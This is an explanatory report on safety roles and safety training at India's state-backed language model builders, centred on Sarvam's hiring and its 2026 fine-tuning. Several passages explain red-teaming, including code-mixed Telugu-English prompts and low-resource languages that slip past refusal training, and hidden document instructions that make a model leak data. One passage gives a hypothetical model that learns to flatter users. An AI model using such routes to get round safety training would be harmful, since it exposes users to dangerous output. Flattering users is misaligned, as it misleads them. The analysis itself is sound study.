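# Safety staffing at India's sovereign language model projects

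## India's sovereign model programme and what counts as a safety role

A sovereign model is an AI model built inside a country, under domestic control and usually with state support. Since 2024 India's government has run a programme in which companies and university groups build such models, mostly language models for Indic languages (the languages of India, 22 of which the constitution lists). In January 2025 the government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, for safety research and testing. It is harder to find out who, if anyone, at these organisations has the job of making the models safe, and where Indian safety researchers work if they don't work there. The answer depends on which organisations the state supports, on what terms, and which jobs count as safety roles.

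### The IndiaAI Mission

The programme is called the IndiaAI Mission. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so that is about $1.2 billion. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the Mission and divides it into seven pillars. A junior minister, Jitin Prasada, gave Parliament the allocation for each in MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025):

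| Pillar | What it pays for | ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Cheap access to the chips that train AI models | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI startups | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 882.94 |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for farming, health, government and similar uses | 689.05 |
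| Datasets Platform | Shared public data | 199.55 |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety projects, tools and guidelines | 20.46 |

Another ₹102.69 crore goes to overheads and contingencies, five times the allocation for Safe and Trusted AI, the pillar that is setting up the safety institute. That pillar gets about 0.2% of the total budget. These figures date from February 2025, and the ministry may have moved money since, but only a large shift would change these proportions much.

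Builders, the companies and university consortia that train the sovereign models, apply to the Innovation Centre with a technical plan, a data strategy, their team's credentials, a budget and milestones. Expert committees choose among the applicants. The ministry published its selection criteria on 30 January 2025 in *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (MeitY, 2025). One criterion is "ethical compliance", under which the ministry asks applicants to comply with the data-protection law and the Information Technology Act and to have a strategy for mitigating bias. The published criteria do not require applicants to test a model for dangerous output or to employ anyone to do so, though the agreements with individual builders may require more.

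Much of the help comes as computing time. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a group at the Indian Institute of Science, describes the general scheme. Users register on a portal and submit a short proposal listing the hardware they need. A committee judges every subsidy request on clarity, national importance, social benefit and the team's experience. The subsidy can cover up to 40% of the cost, which brings the cheapest graphics processing units (GPUs) down to about ₹70 an hour.

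Foundation-model builders appear to get better terms than that. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* cites unnamed sources who told the news site Moneycontrol that foundation-model projects pay nothing for compute and that the 40% rate is for everyone else. But a June 2026 report, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, still gives 40% as the rate for the selected companies, so it's unclear which terms they get.

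Builders can also get grants, which the ministry pays as they reach agreed milestones. According to Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products*, a review for the Indian think tank IMPRI, the support includes an allocation for "ancillary expenses such as datasets and personnel". So the Mission can pay salaries, and a builder that wanted a safety researcher could have budgeted for one.

In return the state may take shares. In the best-documented case, the Bengaluru startup Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures (loans that must turn into shares) in exchange for subsidised GPU time. In June 2026 the Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported that these would convert during a funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion, probably into a stake of 1–2%. At that price the stake would be worth $15–30 million, close to the value of the state's support, which PIB,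 the government's press office, puts at about ₹247 crore ($26 million). In the same round the IT company HCLTech agreed to buy 10.5% (Business Recorder, *India's HCLTech to buy 10.5% stake in Sarvam AI*, 2026). It is not clear whether the debentures have since converted. Even if they have, a stake of 1–2% would give the ministry little say over whom Sarvam hires.

By July 2026 the ministry had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, according to a parliamentary reply by the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, covered in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). He said the government had sanctioned about 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects across the Mission. That would keep 4,000 GPUs, roughly the number Sarvam has had access to, running for a little over three months. The largest award, ₹988 crore, went to BharatGen, a university consortium. That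 is 48 times the five-year budget for Safe and Trusted AI.

### The builders

MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) names Sarvam, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI as the programme's first four builders. The ministry chose them through a call that drew 506 proposals.

Sarvam came first, in April 2025. It works with AI4Bharat, a language-technology group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, and in February 2026 it launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). On the benchmark scores Sachdeva collects, the larger model does about as well as GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. So it is well short of a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

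BharatGen is a consortium under IIT Bombay, with partner institutes in Madras, Hyderabad, Kanpur, Mandi and Indore. It began under the Department of Science and Technology (DST), which describes the project in *Launch of BharatGen*. The department has budgeted ₹235.16 crore for it, separate from the Mission's money. The consortium plans models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Param2, launched in February 2026, has 17 billion.

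Gnani.ai makes voice systems. It committed to building a 14-billion-parameter model for the Mission that processes speech in several languages in real time. It also launched a set of voice tools called Vachana in February 2026.

Chariot launched its Chariot-1 language and speech models on 26 November 2026. The ministry's statement, relayed in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), describes it as one of the first four teams selected, but the four names of May 2025 do not include Chariot. It most likely holds Gan AI's place, since the other three teams still go by their own names and the two companies share a founder. Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, identifies Chariot's founders as Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan, and Bhooshan also founded Gan in 2021, according to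 Inc42's company profile, *Gan*. This is an inference, because neither the ministry's statement nor Faisal mentions Gan AI. Faisal also dates Chariot's founding to 2026, so it may be a new company rather than Gan renamed. Any search for Chariot's staff therefore has to cover both names.

Soket AI's project is an open-source model of 120 billion parameters for defence, healthcare and education. In November 2026, Soket AI and another builder, ZenteiQ, released models that can run on machines cut off from outside networks (Hindustan Times, *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models*, 2026).

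ZenteiQ belongs to a second group of eight, which the ministry announced in September 2025 and which also includes BharatGen. The other seven mostly have narrower aims, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* sets out:

| Builder | Planned model |
|---|---|
| Tech Mahindra | Indic language model, 8 billion parameters, and a platform for government services |
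| Fractal Analytics | Reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters, some for medicine |
| Avataar AI | Avatar model for Indian languages, 70 billion parameters |
| ZenteiQ | Science and engineering model |
| Genloop | Small models, 2 billion parameters each, for all 22 listed languages |
| NeuroDX (Intellihealth) | Healthcare model that reads brain signals, 20 billion parameters |
| Shodh AI | Materials-science model, 7 billion parameters |

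Of the twelve short project descriptions, only Genloop's mentions safety. Its models are to focus on "safe reasoning". The list may be incomplete, because ANI's account of the July 2026 reply names only a few of the 20 proposals.

Journalists often group Krutrim with these builders, as in *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026). Krutrim was started by Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola. It trained its own language model from scratch, and it now sells cloud computing and runs a consumer assistant. But it is not among the four builders of May 2025, the eight of September 2025 listed in Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*, or the models that Vaishnaw singled out in July 2026. Krutrim therefore appears to be a privately funded builder with no Mission award for its models, though the unnamed proposals leave some room for error. It has also laid off nearly 200 people,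 with the linguistics team hit hardest (Business Today, 2026).

### Four kinds of safety work

People use "AI safety" for jobs that have little in common. Content safety is work to stop a model producing harmful, illegal or biased output. An engineer who builds a filter for caste slurs in Hindi does content safety. A filter that covers only Devanagari script is not enough, because many people type Hindi in Latin letters.

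Safety training changes the model itself. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Developers then train it further on examples of how to behave, and safety training is the part of this that teaches it to refuse or handle harmful requests. For example, the model has to answer a farmer who asks in Bengali how much pesticide to use on his field, but decline to tell a man asking in Bengali how to poison his neighbour with the same pesticide. A team that trains it only on English pairs of this kind can't be sure that it will treat Bengali speakers the same way.

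Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. A tester might ask in English how to forge a caste certificate, get a refusal, and then ask again in a mixture of Telugu and English. Many Indians write this way, using two languages in one sentence, which is called code-mixing. If the model now gives instructions, the tester has found a gap in its safety training.

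Alignment researchers work on making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Suppose a company trains a model on ratings from Tamil speakers, and the raters give higher marks to polite and agreeable answers. The model may learn to agree with a user who is wrong about her diabetes medicine. A slur filter won't catch this, because the answer contains no slurs. An alignment researcher would try to find out whether the model has learned to please people instead of helping them, and how to change the training so that it doesn't.

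Indian builders also speak of values in another sense. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's founding director, says in Shaastra, a magazine of IIT Madras, that India must control "the values embedded in post-training", the stages after pretraining. He wants models to reflect Indian philosophical traditions and social realities. This work overlaps with alignment because it concerns what a model's makers intend, but a person could do it well full-time without looking for ways the model might cause harm.

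### The test for a dedicated safety role

A dedicated safety role is a paid post whose main duty, as stated in an advert, a contract or a staff page, is to find, measure or reduce harm from AI models. This excludes unpaid advisers and volunteers. The work must concern how developers train models, how models behave or how to test them. All four kinds of work qualify, but recording which kind a post involves is useful because a company with five content-safety engineers may have nobody on alignment.

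An engineer who spends a tenth of her time on refusals and the rest on making training faster fails the test, because safety is not her main duty. Ten engineers like her put in as many hours on safety as one full-time specialist, yet their company scores zero and the specialist's company scores one. A company that scores zero may therefore still do a fair amount of safety work. The test counts posts rather than hours because, when a launch deadline gets close, each of the ten can drop her safety work and still be good at her job, while the specialist can't.

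A data-protection officer doesn't hold a safety role either, although the post is paid and protects people from real harm. The job concerns how the company collects, stores and shares personal data, and it would be the same if the company had no model. This case matters in India because the Mission's selection criteria include the data-protection law, which gives a builder a reason to appoint a data-protection officer that it doesn't have for appointing a red-teamer. The role would count if its main duty became, for example, testing whether a model outputs people's identity numbers from its training data.

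The manager of safety grants is harder to classify. By February 2025 the Safe and Trusted AI pillar had selected eight projects, on subjects such as tools for auditing algorithms, fairness tests and machine unlearning (making a trained model lose particular content). An official who runs these grants has a paid post, and safety is her main duty, but she doesn't count as a safety researcher because she reads applications and checks milestones while other people work on the models. If IIT Jodhpur, which won the unlearning grant, uses it to hire a researcher to remove harmful material from models full-time, that researcher counts, but a professor who supervises the project alongside teaching does not. The manager may do more for safety than any single researcher, since she helps decide which of them get paid, and that is a reason to count safety administrators separately.

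### What public records can show about a company's staff

Applying the test requires a job description, and private companies rarely publish those for posts they have already filled. An advert shows that a company meant to fill a post, but a staff profile, or a technical paper that credits someone with safety work, is better evidence that the post exists. Company databases are much less useful. Inc42's profile of Gan, for example, gives an employee count of 122 but doesn't break down what those people do. The Centre for Society and Policy, which mapped India's AI companies partly from a commercial database, warns that even data on startup revenues and GPU purchases is proprietary or incomplete in public sources. Public information about job duties is unlikely to be more complete.

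It is harder to show that a company has no safety post than to show that it has one. The company may fill the post through a recommendation and never advertise it. It may call the post "trust" or "evaluation", hand the work to a contractor, or take the advert down after a month. Researchers can therefore report only that no such post appeared in certain records on a certain date.

An empty search is stronger evidence when a real post would have been likely to show up. If the odds are even that a builder has a safety post, and a real post would appear in the records four times out of five, an empty search lowers the probability to about 17%. If a real post would appear only one time in five, the probability falls only to about 44%. These numbers are illustrative, but builders do differ in how likely a post is to show up. Some publish a long model card (the document that describes a model's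 training, uses, tests and limits) and credit everyone who worked on it. If no safety staff appear there, that is decent evidence that there are none. But a startup with a two-page website could employ three red-teamers without any public trace of them.

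## Team sizes, job titles and vacancies at the model builders

Far more is publicly known about Sarvam's staff than about the other builders'. A newspaper has named most of its core model team, and the company describes many of its vacancies in detail. None of the 2026 job titles or adverts found meets the test for a dedicated safety role, though one advert comes close. The vacancy evidence covers only Sarvam, so it doesn't show whether BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Chariot or Krutrim has advertised a safety post.

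### Sarvam's staff

A small group builds Sarvam's language models. In March 2026, Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* quoted a co-founder as saying that the core group has about 15 people and that 30–40 people work on models in all. Those outside the core group presumably work on speech, vision and translation.

Figures for Sarvam's total headcount vary. *India's First Sovereign AI Startup* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives more than 100 employees in March, and the jobs tracker TrueUp gave 120 in June. On 29 November, the *Sarvam AI* page of Khosla Ventures, one of its investors, gave a range of 201 to 1,000. Filling all 59 of its June openings would have brought Sarvam to only about 180, so either it has hired more people than that or the two sites count differently. Fast growth is plausible, because Sarvam raised about $309 million in its latest funding round (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's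 AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). But nobody seems to have published a newer figure for the model team than the one from March.

Kanchwala lists 14 members of that team with their titles. Six are machine-learning engineers and two are machine-learning researchers. The others include a language-model researcher, an AI engineer, a research fellow and two people with founding-team titles, one of whom works on model training. Nobody has safety, alignment or responsible AI in their title.

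The fourteenth person's title is "Product, Model Behaviour & Evaluations". Kanchwala describes this job as ensuring that "the models actually do what they claim", which is a check on performance. The post fails the test on that description, though a fuller one could change the result. But a model's behaviour includes what it refuses to do, so if anyone in the core group looked after safety, it was quite possibly this person.

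The article was written to celebrate the team, not to serve as a staff register, but it covers nearly all of the core group. It is therefore decent evidence that the group had no full-time safety specialist in March 2026, but much weaker evidence about the other 16 to 26 people who worked on models.

### Sarvam's vacancies

Sarvam AI listed 20 vacancies on its careers page on 18 February 2026, the same month it launched its two large models. Ten were in engineering, six in sales and business development, three in marketing and one in product management. None had safety, alignment, red-teaming, trust or responsible AI in its title. The list may be incomplete, since the page also had filters for design, legal and the founder's office but listed no jobs under them.

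By June, TrueUp counted 59 openings: 29 in software engineering, ten in AI, ten in marketing, five in product management, two in business development and three in smaller categories. A safety researcher would probably fall under AI, so the categories don't show whether any of the openings were for safety work. In August, Startup Jobs' *Sarvam* also listed 59 posts but showed only six titles to non-subscribers. None of the six concerned model safety, but if one of the 59 posts had, a random six would have included it only about one time in ten, so this is very weak evidence that there were no safety posts.

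The text of individual adverts is more useful. Six posts that Sarvam advertised in 2026 come near enough to safety to need checking:

| Post | When advertised | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Principal Security Engineer | February and June | Protect products, interfaces and infrastructure from attack |
| Product Manager (Models) | February | Manage speech models and evaluation |
| Compliance post | April | Obtain certifications and track risks |
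| Data Scientist, Evaluations, Chanakya | July | Test whether outputs are good enough to deploy |
| Head of Security | August | Run information security |
| Product post for models | August | Set quality standards and manage releases |

The data scientist role is the hardest to classify as safety or non-safety work. Chanakya appears to be Sarvam's line for defence and other strategic work, since Sarvam AI's *ML Ops Engineer, Chanakya* puts that engineer in charge of models across "all defence and strategic sector deployments". Sarvam AI's *Data Scientist* describes a role designing tests for tasks such as summarising commands, understanding documents and reasoning about maps. The data scientist would test systems before and after deployment, look for failure modes and unusual cases, and build datasets for fine-tuning and evaluation. Sarvam wants applicants who know red-teaming methods and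 counts practical experience of red-teaming as a bonus.

There is a reasonable case for counting this post as a safety job, since it is full-time and focuses on how models behave. The advert concerns uses "where a wrong answer carries real consequences", and in a military setting a wrong answer can get people killed. If a model drops the word "not" when summarising an order, this data scientist should catch the mistake.

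But the post's stated purpose is to measure quality, which clients help to define. Suppose a user asks the system to map the homes of a journalist's relatives, and it finds them all. That answer would get full marks on a test of geospatial reasoning. A safety tester would ask whether the system should have answered at all, but the data scientist's listed duties don't require that. The post therefore narrowly falls outside the definition of a safety job. Someone using a broader definition could fairly count it, which would bring Sarvam's total to one advertised post, with no evidence yet that anybody has filled it.

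The post matters more now than it did in July because Sarvam AI has since announced a joint framework with the headquarters of the Integrated Defence Staff for adopting AI across the army, navy and air force. The October announcement was on Sarvam's home page as of 25 November 2026.

The security posts are easier to rule out, although one mentions red-teaming. Sarvam AI wanted its principal security engineer to carry out "targeted adversarial testing and red-teaming" to help find vulnerabilities in its products and infrastructure. In information security, a red team attacks a company's systems, for example by trying to get past a login or read another customer's files. Someone who red-teams a model for safety may need only an ordinary account and a well-chosen question. The two jobs overlap when, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a document to make a model leak data, but this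 engineer's main duty is to keep attackers out. Sarvam AI's *Head of Security* advertises for a chief information security officer with the same main duty.

The compliance post, which Sarvam advertised through the recruitment site Grapevine, resembles the data-protection officer's job. Its holder would lead certification under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two information-security standards, and HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. They would also prepare for new AI regulations and keep a register of risks, including "LLM-specific threats" (LLM stands for large language model). Recording a threat is different from testing a model for it, so this post does not qualify either. But if India ever required builders to test their models for safety, Sarvam would probably ask this person to arrange it.

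Both product posts involve evaluation. Sarvam AI's *Product Manager (Models)* is also responsible for speech recognition and text-to-speech. For the August post, Sarvam AI defined quality as accuracy, speed, cost per call, robustness and "the failure modes that matter to real deployments". Harmful output could be one of those failure modes, but it would be a small part of a job that also includes launches, customer feedback and release planning.

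### What Sarvam hires people to do

Most of Sarvam AI's technical vacancies are for making models more capable or cheaper to run. In a May 2026 listing, *ML Researcher, Foundational Models*, the company sought someone to work on open questions that will shape its next models, and told applicants, "This is not a fine-tuning role." Safety training is often done through fine-tuning, so this researcher would probably do little safety training.

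Sarvam AI also sought an engineer to maintain its training infrastructure. The engineer would spread training runs over many GPUs and keep them from failing, because a slow data loader or a faulty network switch can waste weeks of work and millions of dollars. Sarvam AI's *Researcher, Vision* covers models that handle both images and text, from data collection to production. NVIDIA's *Ashwin Srinivasan* profiles a founding engineer at Sarvam who works on inference (running finished models to answer users), adapting models to different hardware and getting them from research into production.

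These priorities fit the business, because at Sarvam's volume a small saving on each answer adds up to a lot of money. By August 2026, according to Dhruvaraj, Sarvam's inference service handled more than two million conversations a day and its speech models transcribed over 500,000 hours of audio a month. The company was also building a model with more than one trillion parameters, about ten times the size of its largest released model.

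It also means that rare failures happen often. If, for illustration, one conversation in 100,000 went badly wrong, that would be 20 a day, so Sarvam has a practical reason to have somebody look for such failures. It has raised close to $349 million since 2023, so a lack of money is unlikely to be what stops it from hiring one specialist.

### BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Chariot

BharatGen's staff are harder to count because they don't all work for one employer. The project's nine institutions work through a not-for-profit company, the BharatGen Technology Foundation, according to IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative*. Some contributors may be on the company's payroll, while others are professors and students at the nine institutions.

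Two partial figures are available for BharatGen. It credits 22 authors with Param-1, its earlier text model of 2.9 billion parameters. That number isn't comparable with Sarvam's 15 engineers, because an author list can include professors who gave the project a few hours a week and leave out people who cleaned the data. BharatGen also lists a team of one professor and three PhD researchers at IIT Kanpur. Nine teams of that size would make 36 people, but IIT Bombay leads the consortium and probably has a larger team.

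None of the four people at Kanpur has a safety title, but this is hardly evidence that they don't work on safety, because the page gives only academic ranks and degrees. A doctoral student who spent three years on toxic output in Bengali would be listed as "Ph.D", just like one who worked on spelling correction.

BharatGen's models and tools give a better idea of where its effort goes. For Param-1, the team adapted a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, to the structure of Indian words. A tokenizer made for English tends to cut Hindi words into many small fragments, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use. IIT Bombay also describes a speech-recognition model trained on over 2,000 hours of Hindi audio, 19 speech-synthesis models and a model that reads Indian forms and certificates.

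BharatGen has also built sample applications on these models, including Krishi Saathi, a WhatsApp voice bot that advises farmers on crops and pest control. Someone should check that it doesn't recommend a dangerous dose of pesticide. That task could well fall to the application's developers or an agricultural expert, neither of whom would need a safety title.

No headcount is available for Gnani.ai. Business Today covers its products and its more than 200 customers, but not the size of its staff. The company works on speech in 12 Indic languages, and one of its models can clone a voice from a short sample, sometimes only a few seconds long. A bank's call centre could use this, but so could a fraudster impersonating a family member. Gnani.ai therefore clearly needs safety work that a text-model builder may not need, but it is not known whether the company employs anyone to do it.

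Chariot has no published headcount either. Inc42's figure for Gan applies to Chariot only if the two are the same company or share their staff.

### Krutrim's layoffs and change of business

Krutrim once employed far more language specialists than Sarvam had staff. Its linguistics team had nearly 600 people before its 2025 layoffs, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees Amid Slow Traction*, which cites The Economic Times. Krutrim made a small round of cuts in June, then laid off more than 100 people in July, mostly linguists who between them worked in ten languages.

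Krutrim laid off about 50 more linguists in September, including specialists in Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi, Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs* reports. By then the linguistics team was down to about 400, according to the trade site SightsIn Plus. The trade publication People Matters reports that over 200 people, including senior leaders, left between June and September.

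Krutrim shrank from more than 550 employees in August 2025 to roughly 150–160 in March 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?* The September layoffs account for only a small part of that loss of about 400 people. In July 2026 Krutrim reportedly cut another 20 to 25 jobs, this time in product and engineering, according to HR Katha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026).

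According to Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026), Krutrim turned to cloud services in late 2025, moving money and staff to that business and pausing its chip design. The company reported revenue of about ₹300 crore for the financial year 2025–26, three times the previous year's, and its first annual profit. Inc42 adds that Krutrim has paused work on its language model and withdrawn Kruti, its consumer assistant. Krutrim is therefore not currently developing a language model and has less reason to employ safety staff for one.

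It is unclear whether the linguists did safety work. A Krutrim spokesperson told People Matters that the company no longer needed parts of the team because a data annotation project was complete. Annotators label text or recordings so that a model can learn from them. SightsIn Plus also mentions text-to-speech work. The closest sign of safety work comes from Sharma, a writer for the same site, who reports that linguists had joined Krutrim's AI training and evaluation teams. But evaluating a Malayalam answer may only mean checking its grammar.

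Some of them may well have labelled abusive text or marked answers as offensive, as annotators often do. However, no coverage of the layoffs mentions this, and their main duty appears to have been general annotation, so there is no basis for saying that Krutrim dismissed a safety team. It did lose many of the people it would have needed to build one, since a filter for abuse in Punjabi, for example, requires Punjabi speakers who can recognise abuse, including abuse that looks harmless in translation.

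### What a missing title shows

A team of 15 could reasonably give its safety work to whoever already works on post-training, and their job titles would not show it. For example, one engineer Kanchwala lists has the title "ML Engineer" and works on scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Developers use this method to improve a model's mathematics and coding, and they can also use it to teach refusals.

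This excuse has become weaker as Sarvam has grown. Over 2026 it advertised separately for staff in vision, training infrastructure, information security, compliance and the evaluation of defence systems. A company that divides its work this finely could also have a post for model safety. Sarvam sought two kinds of security specialist but no safety specialist in any advert traced so far, which probably reflects its priorities. The evidence is incomplete, because most of the 59 posts open in June and August are known only as a total.

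The evidence for the other builders is too thin to support even this much. Academic teams are also harder to assess because it is difficult to tell from their job titles who works on safety. Shaastra (2026) describes a researcher at AI4Bharat, the IIT Madras group that works with Sarvam, who is helping to develop a set of safety and capability tests for Indian conditions. One of his interests is whether models can recognise scams common in India and flag suspicious requests involving Aadhaar, the national identity number. His title is "postdoctoral researcher", so a search for safety titles would have missed him.

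## What the builders' own documents say about safety work

Technical reports and model cards can show what safety work a builder did even when its job titles don't. Sarvam trained its 2026 models to handle harmful requests but published no safety scores with them. BharatGen removed offensive text from its fine-tuning data, but in 2025 it released a chat model that it said had not yet gone through safety alignment. The training details it has published for Param2, its larger 2026 model, don't mention safety alignment.

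### Five questions about each release

The table below covers safety training, red-teaming, safety benchmarks, admitted limits, and any usage policy or contact for reporting faults. "Not stated" means the builder's documents don't mention the work, though the builder may have done it. "Stated as not done" means the builder said the work was still to come. A dash means there is no finding either way.

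| Release | Safety training | Red-teaming | Safety benchmarks | Limits admitted | Usage policy or fault contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M (2025) | Removal of political and other bias; refusal training not stated | Not stated | TruthfulQA on NVIDIA's card, without a score | Weak recall of facts | Not stated by Sarvam; NVIDIA gives its own contact |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B (2026) | Yes, on general and India-specific risks; languages not stated | Yes, automated; by whom not stated | Not stated | Safety limits not stated | Not stated, apart from an open licence |
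| Param-1, paper (2025) | Filtering of Hindi and English data; refusal training not stated | Not stated | ToxiGen, as a chart for English | Safety limits not stated | Not stated |
| Param-1-2.9B-Instruct (2025) | Stated as not done, apart from "preliminary-level" measures | Not stated | TruthfulQA, 28.0 to 43.8 depending on the scoring; "rigorous evaluation" stated as not done | May give unsafe answers, fail to refuse, or yield to jailbreaks | Research use only; invites users to report issues |
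| Param2 (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | TruthfulQA, 46.4 | "Early" checkpoint | Non-commercial licence; list of intended uses |
| Krutrim's latest language model | – | – | – | – | – |
| Chariot-1 (2026) | – | – | – | – | – |

For Param2, "not stated" refers to the card's sections on training and benchmarks. The last column covers only what comes with the model. A company may set further rules in its apps' terms of service.

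TruthfulQA is the closest thing to a safety benchmark in most of these documents. Its 817 questions test whether a model answers truthfully or repeats common falsehoods. BharatGen's *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking* reports a score of 46.4 for Param2 and 52.9 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The test can't show whether a model refuses harmful requests, because accurate instructions for forging an identity card are still truthful. No document in the table gives a score for such refusals.

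Chariot-1's row is empty because the model is new. The ministry's launch statement, carried by IANS, covers languages, efficiency and speech but doesn't mention safety. A web search on 6 December 2026, ten days after the launch, found no model card. Chariot may not have published one yet.

Krutrim's row is empty for a different reason. *India's Frontier AI Research Lab* is a catalogue with about a line on each product, such as a speech model and a translator, so the lack of anything on safety is hardly evidence that Krutrim does no safety work. The gap also matters less now that Krutrim has paused work on its language model.

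### Sarvam-M's character training

Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M in May 2025. It made the model by further training Mistral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral. *Sarvam-M* is a long report that covers failed experiments, but it does not describe any refusal training, red-teaming or safety benchmarks. Because the report is so detailed, the omission is decent evidence that Sarvam did none of this work.

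Sarvam did do "character training". It used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to look for answers in its training data that were biased towards a political body, ideology, region, culture, nationality or race. This flagged about 0.5% of the answers, and Sarvam had models rewrite them. In one example, the answer to a question about redrawing American electoral districts stated China's policy of not interfering in other countries. That answer probably came from one of the Chinese DeepSeek models that Sarvam used to write training data.

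Sarvam rewrote about 5% of the answers to fit Indian customs and institutions, ten times as many as it rewrote to remove bias. Removing bias counts as content safety, so at least one person at Sarvam did some safety work in 2025.

Sarvam-M may also have learned some refusals from other companies' models, which wrote the answers it was trained on and which refuse some requests. If Sarvam's 3.7 million prompts included harmful ones, Sarvam-M would have learned to copy the refusals, but Sarvam doesn't say whether it included any. Sarvam-M probably inherited few refusals from Mistral Small, because Sarvam started from the base version, which has no chat training, according to NVIDIA's *sarvam-m* (2025).

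NVIDIA's model card for Sarvam-M lists TruthfulQA among the model's tests, but this is weak evidence that Sarvam ran it. The results on the card cover eight other models in 21 European languages and leave out Sarvam-M, so someone seems to have copied them from another card.

### How Sarvam trained its 2026 models to handle harmful requests

Sarvam AI's next models had much more safety training. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes the main steps in a single paragraph.

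Sarvam wrote a taxonomy of risks and a specification of how the model should behave. It based the specification on the "constitutions" that frontier companies publish for their models. Sarvam describes its specification as internal, so outsiders can't check whether a particular answer breaks its rules.

It then built a set of prompts covering standard and India-specific risks. It gives no examples, but one might be a request for a WhatsApp message warning that child kidnappers have arrived in a certain village. Mobs in India have killed people over such messages, which a developer elsewhere might see as gossip.

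Sarvam used automated red-teaming to find harder cases. In this method, one language model typically writes thousands of attempts to get a harmful answer and another picks out those that worked. Sarvam added the prompts it found to its dataset. It doesn't say who ran the process, but its own staff probably did, because it says it developed and carried out all stages of training in-house.

Sarvam paired these prompts with safe answers that followed its policy. A safe answer can do more than refuse. For the kidnapping rumour, the model could decline to write the message and explain how to check the story with the police.

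The model then learns from these pairs through supervised fine-tuning. Sarvam doesn't give its formula, but Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025), in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, describe the standard one. For a prompt x and an approved answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_T, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the approved answer. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a 10% chance, that word adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.1. Training therefore makes the approved answer more likely for this prompt, and usually for similar ones. Nothing in the formula ensures that the model will also refuse when someone words the request differently, which is why Sarvam needed varied prompts and jailbreaks.

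The last stage is reinforcement learning. Sarvam AI uses its own variant of a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In the standard version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers a harmful request eight times, and a judge scores six safe answers 1 and two harmful ones 0. Each safe answer gets an advantage of about 0.6 and each harmful one about −1.7, so training strongly discourages the harmful answers. If all eight are safe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This kind of safety training therefore depends on red-teamers to keep finding prompts that sometimes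 produce harmful answers.

The safety training Sarvam describes ends with the supervised stage. It isn't clear that the company also used reinforcement learning for safety. The prompts it lists for reinforcement learning cover mathematics, coding, science, web search and tool use. It rewarded correct results and scored answers for following instructions, format, structure and overall quality. "Overall quality" could include safety, but Sarvam doesn't say so.

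Reinforcement learning could have undone some of that training. Many developers reduce the reward when the model drifts too far from its earlier version. Sarvam left this penalty out because it conflicts with earning more reward. But the penalty also helps preserve behavior that the rewards don't cover, which may include refusing harmful requests. A model rewarded mainly for solving problems and following instructions could become less likely to refuse. The effect may be small, and a safety test before and after this stage would measure it.

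Sarvam's published results don't include such a test. The main results table for the 105B model covers 14 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and web search. Sarvam also built an Indian-language benchmark by translating 110 prompts on general chat, science, mathematics and coding into 22 languages, each in two scripts, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Adding 50 harmful requests would have shown whether the model refuses as reliably in Santali as in Hindi. The index of the model card for Sarvam's smaller model, *Sarvam-30B*, lists no section on safety or limits.

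Still, somebody wrote the taxonomy and the specification, and somebody built the dataset, so Sarvam's model team did safety work even though none of its public job titles mentioned safety. The post doesn't show whether this took one person a year or several people a few weeks, and only the first would suggest a dedicated role.

### What changes in Hindi and code-mixed prompts

Developers do most safety training in English, and it works less well in other languages. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a project that tests models on Indian risks, cites a finding by Yong and colleagues that requests in languages with little training data got past the safety training of frontier models, including GPT-4.

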